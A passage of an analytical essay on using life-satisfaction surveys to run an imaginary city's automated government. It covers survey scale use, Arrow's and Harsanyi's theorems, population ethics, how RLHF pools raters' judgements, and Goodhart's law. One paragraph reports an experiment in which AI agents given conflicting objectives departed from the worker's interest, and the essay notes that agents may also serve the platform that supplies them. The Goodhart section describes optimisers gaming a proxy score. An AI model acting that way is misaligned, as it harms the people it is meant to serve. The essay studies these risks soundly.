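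A more direct approach is to ask people how they space the answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, revised in June 2026, had 1,127 people in Britain and the United States rate their lives from 0 to 10 and then move sliders to show the distance between each pair of neighbouring answers. They summarise the result as

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) ÷ (largest possible standard deviation).

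C is 0 when all the gaps are equal, and 1 when the whole distance lies between two neighbouring answers. The average C was about 0.17 among participants who passed checks on attention and understanding. More than a third said they meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods gave broadly similar averages, including one in which people rated their height on a scale and then stated it as a number.

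By this measure, the two towns tie at C = 0.1, so ordinary unevenness is enough to reverse their ranking. However, a top answer worth 3 units implies a C of 0.33, about twice the average. Kaiser and Vendrik also suspect that people use three-point scales less evenly than longer ones.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. If satisfaction scores only rank how satisfied people are, about 60% of the estimates can change sign depending on the spacing assumed between scores. If the spacing is only as uneven as people typically make it, this falls to 25%, which includes almost none of the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. So the research is usually right about whether something is good or bad for satisfaction.

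Satisfaction surveys show whether something is good or bad for people much more reliably than they show how good or bad it is, which a government needs to know to set a budget. Using 1.2 million American survey responses, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimate the extra income that would offset the effect of unemployment on how people rate their lives. For someone on the median income of $54,000, the estimate is about $226,000 a year if the steps on the rating scale are equal. If the steps are uneven to an ordinary degree, it could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Suppose a government compares cash payments with a job scheme that costs $250,000 for each year of unemployment it prevents. The scheme looks like poor value if the steps are equal and good value at the top of the range, and the government can't tell from the survey which is right.

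### One resident's 7 and another's

All of this assumes that everyone uses the rating scale in the same way. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues tested this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). They gave about 3,350 people on the online work platform Mechanical Turk calibration questions designed to have the same correct answer for everyone, so that differences in ratings would reflect differences in how people use the scale. They found substantial differences, which were correlated with demographic characteristics.

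That correlation matters more than the size of the differences. Generous and harsh scorers cancel out in a large sample if they are spread evenly around a city, but if older residents give higher marks for the same life, a district full of pensioners will look more content than it is, however many people answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur, by contrast, found that personal characteristics explain very little of how people space the steps on the scale. The two results are compatible, because someone can space the steps evenly and still mark everything a point higher than their neighbour does.

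Some people use only a few focal values on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. The effect is large enough to help explain why education appears to add little to life satisfaction, or even to reduce it, once researchers adjust for income. An automated government that relied on the uncorrected data might therefore cut spending on schools.

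Answers also depend on what people were just thinking about. Frey (2012) notes in *Happiness And Public Policies* that questions about politics can lower the happiness people report immediately afterwards. He cites the economist Angus Deaton, who studied Gallup's daily polls of Americans during the financial crisis that began in 2008. Deaton found that asking about politics first lowered people's ratings of their lives by at least as much as the worst months of the crisis did.

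The imaginary city can remove this problem from its own trend by asking its questions in the same order every day. But it can't control the news, and a resident who has just read about a scandal at city hall is in much the same position as one who has just been asked about politics. Frey considers happiness answers reliable while nothing depends on them, but expects people to answer strategically once a government makes happiness its target.

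### Recovery, or a shifted scale

Comparing each resident's answers with their own past answers avoids many of these problems, as long as they keep using the scale in the same way. A major change in someone's life may alter how they use it.

Suppose a resident loses the use of her legs at 40. Her life satisfaction falls from 8 to 4, then returns to 7 within two years, although she still cannot walk. Psychologists call this adaptation. Her satisfaction may really have recovered because she has found new work and new friends and thinks about other things. Or she may be using the scale differently because she now compares her life with her worst months in hospital. Bond and Lang note that some researchers call this "scale recalibration".

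If the recovery is real, she loses one point a year after the first two years. Over 30 years, that is 30 WELLBYs, or £390,000 at the British Treasury's central value, ignoring discounting. If her 7 now means what a 5 meant before the accident, she loses three points a year, or £1.17 million over the same period. In that case, a program that used the scores unadjusted would spend a third of what it should on preventing such accidents.

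Researchers have some ways to tell the readings apart. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) mentions one that uses people's memories of their past life satisfaction. If the resident called her life an 8 before the accident but now remembers it as a 10, her scale has probably shifted, though she may also be idealising the past. Researchers could also ask what she would give up to walk again. If she would give up a great deal, her 7 may not reflect everything that matters to her.

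Recovery also varies with the kind of event, which suggests that a shifting scale is not the whole explanation. Clark, Diener and colleagues followed Germans over twenty years of surveys and found results consistent with complete adaptation to widowhood and divorce, but little sign of it among unemployed men. If people reset their scale after any misfortune, the unemployed men's reported satisfaction should have recovered too. Even if the recovery is real, it is a separate moral question whether a government may take credit for contentment that people reached by giving up hope of something better.

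### Why choices are no escape

Economists who distrust surveys have traditionally looked at what people choose. If someone accepts a long commute to live in a bigger house, they presumably prefer the bigger house to a shorter commute, and nobody needs to ask them to rate their satisfaction. The method assumes that people choose what is best for them.

Purchases often don't reveal what people prefer. In a supermarket experiment in the United States, the economists Chetty, Looney and Kroft added sales tax to the prices shown on some goods' tags. Customers paid the same at the till, but demand for those goods fell by about 8%. An analyst who infers preferences from purchases would infer different ones depending on which tags were used, and must decide which set of choices counts as a mistake.

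Choices also reflect what people can afford. Someone who stays in a damp flat may have nowhere else to go. And people can't shop individually for clean air or a fair police force, so the evidence from choices has gaps where government matters most. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes researchers using happiness data to learn about welfare or preferences when data on choices are unavailable. A government could therefore use choices to supplement surveys, but not to replace them.

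The link from choice to welfare weakens further when AI agents make the choices. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, consider a worker whose AI agent or employer's software decides how many hours she works. When people choose their own hours well, the last pound they earn is worth just about the effort it takes. A small change in hours then makes almost no difference to their welfare, which is why economists can learn so much from income alone. But an agent may misunderstand what the worker wants, or may also serve the platform that supplies it.

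In an invented example, two workers each earn £30,000 and keep 70p of any extra pound. The first worker's agent overworks her, so she earns her last pound with effort she values at 90p and is 20p worse off. The second worker's agent finds him too little work. He earns his last pound with effort he values at 50p, so he is 20p better off and would like to earn more. If a tax rise leads both agents to cut earnings by £1,000, the change in hours raises the first worker's welfare by about £200 and lowers the second's by about £200. The tax office sees two identical incomes fall by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues call such income welfare-opaque.

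They also tested how AI models choose working hours, in 4,500 runs with five models. Each model picked from a menu of options that listed hours, after-tax income, fatigue, unmet need and a score. When the researchers told the models to serve the worker faithfully, they always chose the option with the highest score. When the researchers gave them conflicting objectives, Claude mostly kept to that option, GLM mostly chose lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly chose higher ones, and Qwen sometimes chose lower and sometimes higher. The models disagreed most when they had only the basic facts about each option, without a score or formula. No real worker took part, so the experiment can't show how often agents misjudge people. But a government that inferred welfare from such choices would need to know which model each worker was using and what its instructions were.

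### What the readings can bear

Lang's own advice, reported by Medical Xpress (2019), is to look beyond GDP but to track suicide, length of life, illness and environmental damage. Bond adds that several measures are better than one summary score. This advice seems too dismissive of satisfaction surveys. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's American data, unemployed people rate their lives about 0.66 points lower than otherwise similar people, and no spacing of the answers can reverse that result. Surveys are good at finding large, lasting harms like this, which show up at every cut-off on the scale. They can also draw attention to misery that income figures miss.

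*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) recommends ranking places by their medians instead of their averages. The median answer is 1 in town A and 0 in town B, so A ranks higher whatever number is assigned to the top answer. But a median barely changes when people far from the middle become more or less satisfied, so a government that steered by it could ignore the most miserable people.

A well-designed trial can also measure the effect of a particular service. Suppose the city offers its counselling service to 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and compares them with 1,000 other applicants. If answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is plausible on a 0-to-10 scale, chance will usually move the difference between the groups by less than 0.2 points. The service should raise satisfaction by a whole point, so the effect would be easy to detect.

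Steering the city day to day requires far more precise measurement. Its bus network raises the satisfaction of 20,000 people by 0.1 points, or 0.004 points when averaged over all 500,000 residents. A daily sample of 2,000 people will often vary by up to 0.09 points either way by chance, more than 20 times the effect of the buses. Even if the city compared a full year of answers from before the new buses with a full year from after, the typical chance error would be almost as large as the effect. If bad political news lowered the average by just 0.05 points, it would hide the benefit of the buses.

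Running trials on everything wouldn't fully solve this, because the software can try so many options. Suppose it tested 1,000 worthless policies, each in a trial as large as the one for counselling. By luck alone, the best would appear to raise satisfaction by about 0.3 points, and a program built to adopt the highest scorer would choose it. A second trial would probably expose the mistake, but it would take months, and the city's software moves the money the same evening.

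## Can everyone's satisfaction be combined into one number?

Even if perfect trials showed exactly how much each resident would gain or lose from a policy, the city would still have to decide between people whose interests conflict. Suppose three citizens face a choice between two policies, which would give them these units of satisfaction with life:

| | Citizen 1 | Citizen 2 | Citizen 3 | Total |
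|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Policy Q | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |

If the city adds up the units, P wins by 18 to 17. If the citizens vote, Q wins, because citizens 2 and 3 both prefer it. Q also wins if the city's rule is to help whoever is worst off, since the lowest score is 5 under Q and 4 under P.

In economics, a social welfare function is a rule that turns the welfare or preferences of all individuals into one ranking or number for society. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, observe that the idea appeals to AI developers because maximising a number is already central to how they train their systems. They warn that imposing a bad one will do harm even if the intentions are good.

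Now suppose citizen 1 scores generously, so her 10 means what the others would call a 5. If the city halves her scores to correct for this, the sum is 13 for P and 14.5 for Q, so Q now comes out ahead. The result of the worst-off rule also changes, from Q to P, because citizen 1 has only 2.5 under Q and the worst-off person is now better off under P. Only the result of the vote stays the same.

A correction smaller than a half would also reverse the sum's ranking of the two policies, because they tie when each of citizen 1's units counts for 0.8 of anyone else's. Layard and De Neve recommend checking the plain sum against other formulas, but here that would only confirm that the answer depends on the formula.

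### Why rankings are not enough

Voting avoids the need to compare one citizen's units with another's, but it can fail to settle on a policy when there is a third option. Suppose policy R gives the citizens 7, 2 and 7 units. Citizens 2 and 3 prefer Q to P, citizens 1 and 2 prefer P to R, and citizens 1 and 3 prefer R to Q. Whichever policy the city adopts, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

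In the middle of the twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he wanted a rule to meet:

- it works whatever preferences people happen to have;
- it always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking does too;
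- no single person's preferences always prevail;
- the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second condition, as the cycle shows. The Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking, fails the last one. Suppose the city adds two weaker versions of P: policy S, which gives 8, 3 and 3, and policy T, which gives 7, 2 and 2. The four places in each ranking now earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Citizen 1 ranks the policies P, S, T, Q and the others rank them Q, P, S, T, so P gets 7 points and Q gets 6. Q would win if P and Q were the only options, so adding two policies that nobody ranks first has changed the result, although no one has changed their mind about P and Q.

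Adding up units of satisfaction avoids both problems. The totals for P, Q and R are 18, 17 and 16, so there is no cycle, and the totals for P and Q stay the same however many other policies the city considers. If everyone prefers one policy to another, that policy also gets the higher total, and no one person's preferences always decide the result. This works because the sum uses how strongly people prefer one option to another, which Arrow had ruled out. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so recording the strength of their preferences would be useless. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include such information.

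The units of satisfaction have to be comparable between people. Knowing how strong each person's preferences are relative to one another isn't enough, because halving citizen 1's units keeps her preferences in the same proportion but reverses the result.

Writers on AI disagree about how much Arrow's theorem matters for automated decisions. Korinek and Balwit take it to show that society can't generally supply the complete set of preferences that an ideal AI system would need. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that the theorem depends on constraints that may not apply to AI systems, including the ban on comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. For a government that measures satisfaction, Eckersley seems right, provided that such comparisons are legitimate.

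### Comparing one person with another

*Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* explains that when Lionel Robbins rejected comparisons of happiness between people, he also undermined a popular argument for taxing the rich to help the poor. A woman may care less about each extra dollar as her income grows, but that doesn't prove that her last dollar matters less to her than a poor man's does to him. Anyone who says it matters less is making an ethical judgement.

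People make these judgements all the time. A nurse treats a patient in agony before one with a mild rash, and a parent gives the last seat on the bus to the more exhausted child. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing people's welfare on common-sense, conceptual and practical grounds. Even some opponents of adding up preferences accept the simplest cases. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree that one person's severe illness should count for more than another's dislike of wearing a mask. They add that every such comparison needs a moral justification, which is close to what Robbins said.

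A city that refuses to judge whether citizen 1's gain outweighs the others' losses still has to adopt P or Q, and its choice will favour one side.

Ng's unit of comparison comes from Edgeworth, who proposed counting the smallest increases in happiness that a person can notice. If citizen 1 can distinguish only half as many steps between 5 and 10 as the others can, the city has a reason to halve her units. This is less arbitrary than guessing, but it gives extra weight to people who notice fine differences in their own moods, and it isn't obvious why they should have a greater claim on public money.

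Rough comparisons can still settle some questions. Suppose the city is confident only that each of citizen 1's units is worth between 0.5 and 1 of anyone else's. R has the lowest total throughout that range, so the city can reject it. It can't choose between P and Q, because which has the higher total depends on whether the weight is above or below 0.8. Korinek and Balwit propose something similar for AI systems in general: they should follow the social rankings on which people broadly agree and leave the rest to politics. That would suit a council with time to argue, but the imaginary city's software has to move the money every evening. Someone must therefore give it an exact weight for citizen 1, and that person in effect chooses the policy.

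### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi tried to show that anyone who accepts a few modest assumptions must add up people's utilities. He began his paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by admitting that the older idea of social welfare as a simple sum had not withstood criticism. Economists had replaced it with a social welfare function that each could choose according to their own values.

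The argument requires putting numbers on preferences, which Harsanyi did using gambles. If the worst outcome for citizen 1 has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 10, and she is indifferent between getting Q for certain and tossing a coin between the two, then Q has a utility of 5 for her. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

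Harsanyi then assumed that:

1. each person's ranking of gambles is consistent in this sense;
2. society's ranking of gambles is consistent in the same sense;
3. if a gamble is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better for society.

It follows that society's utility must be a weighted sum,

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃,

where the weights don't change from one policy to another. Roughly speaking, both the individual and the social utilities are averages over possible outcomes, and a weighted sum is the only way of combining them that keeps this property without overruling unanimous preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that AI researchers cite the theorem as a reason to build systems that maximise a combination of everyone's preferences. It also requires people to agree on how likely each outcome is, which voters seldom do.

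The theorem does not determine the weights. P scores higher if all the weights are 1, but Q scores higher if w₁ is lowered to 0.7. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who has to choose a policy without knowing which citizen they will be, and who has an equal chance of being any of them. This observer expects 6 units from P and about 5.7 from Q, and so chooses P. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people in that position would protect themselves against the worst outcome, and so would choose Q.

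Critics have also questioned the second assumption. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally sick patients. Under expected utility theory, tossing a coin for the kidney is no better than giving it to the first patient, because both results are equally good for society. Many people would say the coin toss is fairer. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* lists the economist Peter Diamond among those who doubt that the social ranking should obey expected utility theory.

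Sen objected to calling Harsanyi's conclusion utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up how well people's lives go, whereas Harsanyi adds up numbers that describe their choices between gambles, and the two can differ. Suppose the figures in the table are the three citizens' true levels of welfare, but the citizens are cautious about risk and choose the gamble with the highest expected logarithm of welfare. Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, is then higher for Q (about 2.26, against 2.20 for P), even though total welfare is higher under P (18, against 17). A prioritarian, who thinks that a gain matters more if it goes to someone worse off, might add the logarithms deliberately. But adding square roots instead, which gives the worse-off a little less extra weight, would put P narrowly ahead.

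Greaves defends Harsanyi against the charge that he confused welfare with something else. She argues that before the invention of expected utility, nobody had a precise enough idea of welfare to say whether one gain was exactly twice as large as another. On her view, Harsanyi gave "welfare" an exact meaning and then showed that, on this meaning, we should add welfare up. She accepts, though, that his theorem supports only a weighted sum.

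This is a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi made a mistake, but it is little help to a government that uses surveys. The city measures each resident's satisfaction by asking them to rate their lives, not by offering them gambles. Harsanyi's theorem would justify adding up those ratings only if they matched the residents' utilities for gambles, apart from the choice of zero and unit, and the theorem gives no reason to think they do.

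### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argues that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person. A student may sensibly put up with two hard years for a much better third, because the same person lives through all three. If the city chooses P over Q, citizen 1 gains 5 units, and citizens 2 and 3 lose 2 each. The total rises by 1, but no one experiences the total. Rawls objects that adding up satisfaction ignores the separateness of persons, since one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss.

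A large population makes the problem worse. Suppose a policy would lower one resident's life satisfaction by 8 points and raise that of each of the city's other 499,999 residents by 0.0001 points. None of the others would notice the difference, but their gains add up to almost 50 points, so a program that maximised the total would adopt the policy.

Many moral theories block such trades by giving people rights. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes rights as claims that individuals hold against groups, and that resist being added together. He suspects that rights will be harder to build into AI systems than utilitarianism is, because reinforcement learning already works by maximising a total reward. If so, engineers could end up building a utilitarian government because it was easier to program.

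Utilitarians reply that they do take individuals seriously, since they count everyone's welfare equally. They add that any choice between P and Q imposes a loss on someone for the benefit of others. Under Q, citizen 1 loses 5 units, and being a separate person doesn't compensate her. Rules that don't add up gains also have harsh results. The worst-off rule ranks giving all three citizens 5 units above giving them 4.9, 10 and 10, so two people would each have to give up 5 units to spare the third a loss of 0.1.

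Utilitarians can defend the unlucky resident's loss by arguing that societies already accept similar trade-offs. Governments set speed limits that save millions of drivers a few minutes, although they know that slower traffic would save some lives. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks many small gains should never outweigh a large loss. However, someone can accept the speed limit and still object to the city's program, because the risk of a road accident falls on nearly everyone who shares the benefit, while the program may identify in advance which resident it will ruin.

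### When a policy changes who exists

All of these examples involve the same three people, whichever policy the city chooses. But policies on housing, migration, child benefits and health care also affect the size of the population. Totals and averages then give different answers, and either answer can be alarming.

P gives the three citizens an average satisfaction of 6. If citizens 2 and 3 moved away, the average would rise to 10, although nobody would be any happier. A program that maximised the city's average could therefore raise it by driving out the least contented residents. Twenty people with 1 unit each have a total of 20, more than P's 18, so a program that maximised the total would choose a crowded city in which everyone's life was barely worth living.

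The total also depends on where the scale has its zero. With a fixed population, we can subtract 2 from everyone's score without affecting the choice between P and Q. But if a life at 2 is neither good nor bad, the twenty people at 1 have lives that are worse than nothing, and adding them lowers the total. A survey that runs from 0 to 10 doesn't show where the neutral point lies.

Eckersley explains that these are examples of a general difficulty. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that any complete ranking of populations must have at least one of six unwelcome implications. Maximising the total leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Maximising the average leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a few people in torment can be better than adding many people who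 are almost as happy as everyone else. For example, if 100 people have a welfare of 9, adding 900 people at 8 lowers the average to 8.1, while adding one tortured person at −10 lowers it only to about 8.8.

The other four implications are no easier to accept. One, for example, is that a population could be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is less happy.

A series of reasonable steps can lead to the same trouble. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 9. Raising them to 9.1 and adding 900 people at 1, whose lives are just worth living, seems no worse because it harms nobody. Putting all 1,000 people at 2 then seems at least as good, because it removes a huge inequality and raises the total from 1,810 to 2,000. Yet most people would say that the original 100 were better off in a way that matters more than the higher total. The proofs that Eckersley describes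 turn conflicts like this into a cycle, much as Condorcet did with votes.

An AI system can't avoid the problem by learning its values from people. According to Eckersley, the conflict lies in people's moral intuitions, so it will show up in the choices of the people who supervise the system. Any complete ranking the system learns must violate some of those intuitions. Eckersley therefore proposes that systems remain uncertain about some comparisons. Even then, if four principles form a cycle, a system that assigns probabilities to which outcome is better must give at least one of the principles a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

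Some philosophers, such as Michael Huemer, think we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any of these answers into a powerful system while people disagree about them so much. The issue hardly arises for a program that plans bus routes, because the routes have little effect on who is born, but it would be much harder to ignore in a program that controlled housing and family policy for decades.

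### Pooling raters in AI training

AI companies face a small version of the same problem when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Usually the company pools everyone's ratings without recording who made them. In doing so, it sets how much each rater counts relative to the others, even if it hasn't thought about it.

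Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that RLHF with pooled ratings is equivalent to a Borda count. RLHF can therefore have the same weakness as the vote between P, Q, S and T, where including two unpopular options changed which of the others won. How a model ranks two answers may depend on which other answers the company included in the comparisons.

Pooling also loses most of the information about how strongly people feel. In the standard model of how raters choose, the probability of picking the better answer is

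1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where d is the difference in how much the rater values the two answers. Treat P and Q as two possible answers and the three citizens as raters. Citizen 1, for whom the difference is 5, picks P about 99% of the time. The other two, for whom it is 2, each pick Q about 88% of the time. Altogether about 41% of the ratings favour P, so Q gets the higher score, although P has the higher total. If P became ten times more valuable to citizen 1, hardly anything would change, because she already picks it almost every time.

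The resulting loss can be large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the average welfare that alignment methods produce with the best achievable average, and find that RLHF can fall far short of it.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines who bears such losses. It assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, a model trained on pooled ratings affects people's welfare exactly as if it picked a rater at random for each question and gave the answer that rater would choose. In the example, this is equivalent to choosing P about 41% of the time and Q the rest, for an average total of 17.41, slightly below the 17.5 from tossing a coin.

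They also prove that if a randomly chosen person makes each decision, there is no limit on how far the result can fall short of the best total. The worst cases arise when a small group cares intensely about something and most other people mildly prefer the opposite. This pattern did not appear in the four sets of real choices they studied, which covered kidney allocation, food charity, trolley problems and chatbot answers, so the worst cases may be rare in practice.

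Both pooled RLHF and a method that maximised total welfare left some of the 2,387 participants in the chatbot data worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to add a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. Raising the floor lowers the average, mostly because of the few people it protects. They acknowledge that whoever sets the floors and weights gains power, but point out that companies already set the weights when they decide whom to recruit as raters.

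Judging RLHF only by how well it maximises welfare would be unfair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that companies usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than how much they would enjoy it. But pooling these judgements can distort them too. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, they will outvote the few who do, and the model will learn to treat the trope as harmless.

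### One optimiser for everyone

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider the most ambitious version of the idea, in which a single powerful AI system works out what every human wants and maximises the combined result. They argue that this would be intractable even if philosophers had solved the problems of comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

Their argument draws on a much older debate about socialism. In 1920, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned all the factories and land would have no market prices for them. Its planners could not tell whether building a bridge from steel or stone would use up fewer resources that people needed elsewhere. Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that the knowledge planners need is scattered among millions of people. When a shopkeeper notices customers asking for something new, for example, suppliers who have never heard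 of the shop learn of the demand through rising prices. An AI planner would face the same task and would also have to infer everyone's preferences and plan for an uncertain future.

Computers have become much faster since then, but speed alone doesn't solve these problems. The economist Oskar Lange was already arguing in the 1960s that computers had made the market's way of solving them look old-fashioned. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite results from computer science showing that for some kinds of planning under uncertainty, no program can always find the best plan, and that for others the work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a government can adopt or reject each of 40 policies, and each affects how well the others work. There are about a trillion combinations, and every additional policy doubles the number, so a computer that is twice as fast can deal with just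 one more policy in the same time.

These results are less damaging than they sound, because they apply to finding the best possible plan in the hardest cases, and a government needs only a better plan than its current one. The AI Economist found useful tax rates for its simulated workers without checking every possible tax code, and real markets don't produce perfect plans either.

More computing power does less to answer Hayek's objection, because much of what a planner needs to know is not in any database. People may not have told anyone their preferences, or may not know them until they face a choice. Collecting more data would fill some of the gaps but reduce privacy. Businesses and citizens would also have faster computers, and their behaviour would become harder to predict as they used those computers to respond to the plan.

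None of this rules out the imaginary city's software. It divides up a public budget and buys its buses at market prices, so it can use much of the information that Mises and Hayek thought a planner would lack. Their argument is strongest against a system that replaces markets altogether. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single planner might be possible, but expect it to be much less efficient than many separate decision-makers.

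Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the political obstacles may be even more important. Nobody with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it serve all of humanity equally. Even companies with a public-spirited mission need money from investors and have to obey the laws of the countries where they are based. The system would also concentrate immense power, and the researchers expect that it would end up imposing its creators' values on everyone else.

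This judgement rests on present incentives, which could change. A government could pay for the system through taxes, so it would not need to please investors. But governments answer to their own citizens, so they have little reason to give foreigners' satisfaction equal weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems, each following norms that the people affected have negotiated for its role.

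## What happens when a satisfaction score becomes the target?

Suppose the city chooses a formula for combining residents' answers and sets departments' budgets by the result. The score now affects people's jobs, so they have a reason to raise it by any means available. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to targets of every kind. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly concluded that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more likely people are to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was supposed to monitor.

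### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart requires neither a mistake nor any dishonesty. Every score contains some error, so choosing the highest scorer means choosing partly for luck. Suppose the city scores proposals for its libraries, and each score S is the true benefit B plus a random error N. If B and N are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean zero, the expected benefit of a proposal that scores s is

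E[B | S = s] = s × Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(N)).

When benefit and error have equal variance, the expected benefit is half the score. A library service that appears to raise life satisfaction by 0.8 points will raise it by 0.4 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because a program that knows the two variances can halve its forecasts. Halving them all leaves the ranking unchanged, so the service with the highest score is still the best choice. The ranking changes only if some scores are noisier than others, for example because one service was tested on 50 people and another on 5,000.

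Extremal Goodhart occurs when a search for higher scores goes beyond the range in which anyone has seen the score work. In the city's records, clinic patients who wait 20 minutes may be more satisfied than those who wait an hour. A program that extrapolates from this might almost eliminate waiting by ending every appointment after three minutes.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the city acts on something that is correlated with contentment but doesn't cause it. Residents who attend public meetings may be more satisfied with their lives because good health and spare time contribute to both attendance and satisfaction. If the city uses attendance as a proxy and pays people £20 to come, it will fill the meetings, but residents will gain little beyond the money.

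Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. A housing manager whose bonus depends on tenants' ratings of the repairs service might send the questionnaire only to tenants whose repairs went well. Manheim and Garrabrant also retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed the snakes.

Pursuing a higher satisfaction score can eliminate the whole benefit to tenants. Suppose the repairs department has 10 units of budget. Each unit spent on repairs adds 1 to tenants' welfare and 1 to the score. Each unit spent on presentation, such as friendly messages just before the questionnaire arrives, adds 1.5 to the score and nothing to welfare. The department gets its highest score, 15, by spending the whole budget on presentation, which leaves tenants no better off.

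| Spending | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on repairs | 10 | 10 |
| 8 on repairs, 2 on presentation | 11 | 8 |
| 10 on presentation | 15 | 0 |

A program that maximises the score picks the last row. It may be impossible to predict this from past data. If every department had always spent a fifth of its budget on presentation, a department with twice the budget would have had twice the score and twice the welfare, so score and welfare would have been perfectly correlated.

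The example assumes that the tenth unit spent on presentation raises the score as much as the first. The loss of welfare depends on how quickly that effect diminishes. If the first unit added 1.5 to the score but each later one added only 0.5, the program would spend 9 units on repairs, for a score of 10.5 and welfare of 9.

### When searching harder does harm

When errors follow a bell curve, as in the library example, considering more proposals still helps on average, but less than the scores suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tails of the error, meaning how common very large errors are. They call the law weak when over-optimising a score is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. The strong form is more likely when the tails are long. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's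 law* (2025) offers a version that does not assume the error is independent of the goal.

When scoring errors have a long tail, searching more policies can lead a city to choose a worse one. Suppose the true benefits of possible policies follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores match these benefits exactly, except that one policy in 10,000 triggers a software fault that adds 20 points. If the city searches 1,000 policies, probably none will trigger the fault, and the best policy will have a benefit and a score of about 3.2. If it searches 100,000, about ten will trigger the fault. The program will choose the best of those ten, which will have a benefit of about 1.5 but a score of more than 21.

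### Objectives that leave things out

A score can also do harm even if it contains no errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an objective that omits some of the things people value. It assumes that people always want more of each thing, that limited resources eventually force trade-offs between these things, and that the system keeps raising its score towards the highest attainable level.

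Their example is a system that recommends content online, but the same arithmetic applies to the city's clinics. Say patients value speed, courtesy, accurate diagnosis and prevention, and their welfare is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The satisfaction score counts only speed and courtesy.

| | Start | Midway | End |
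|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and courtesy (each) | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diagnosis and prevention (each) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Score | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Welfare | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

Welfare rises at first because the clinics had neglected speed and courtesy. A trial that stopped midway would make the score look well chosen. After that, further gains in speed harm diagnosis and prevention more than they help patients, and the clinics end up worse than they began.

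Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits falls to its minimum. They also prove that, under stronger conditions, welfare eventually falls below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns help to ensure. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the clinics, nothing can fall below zero, so the harm stops at 14.1.

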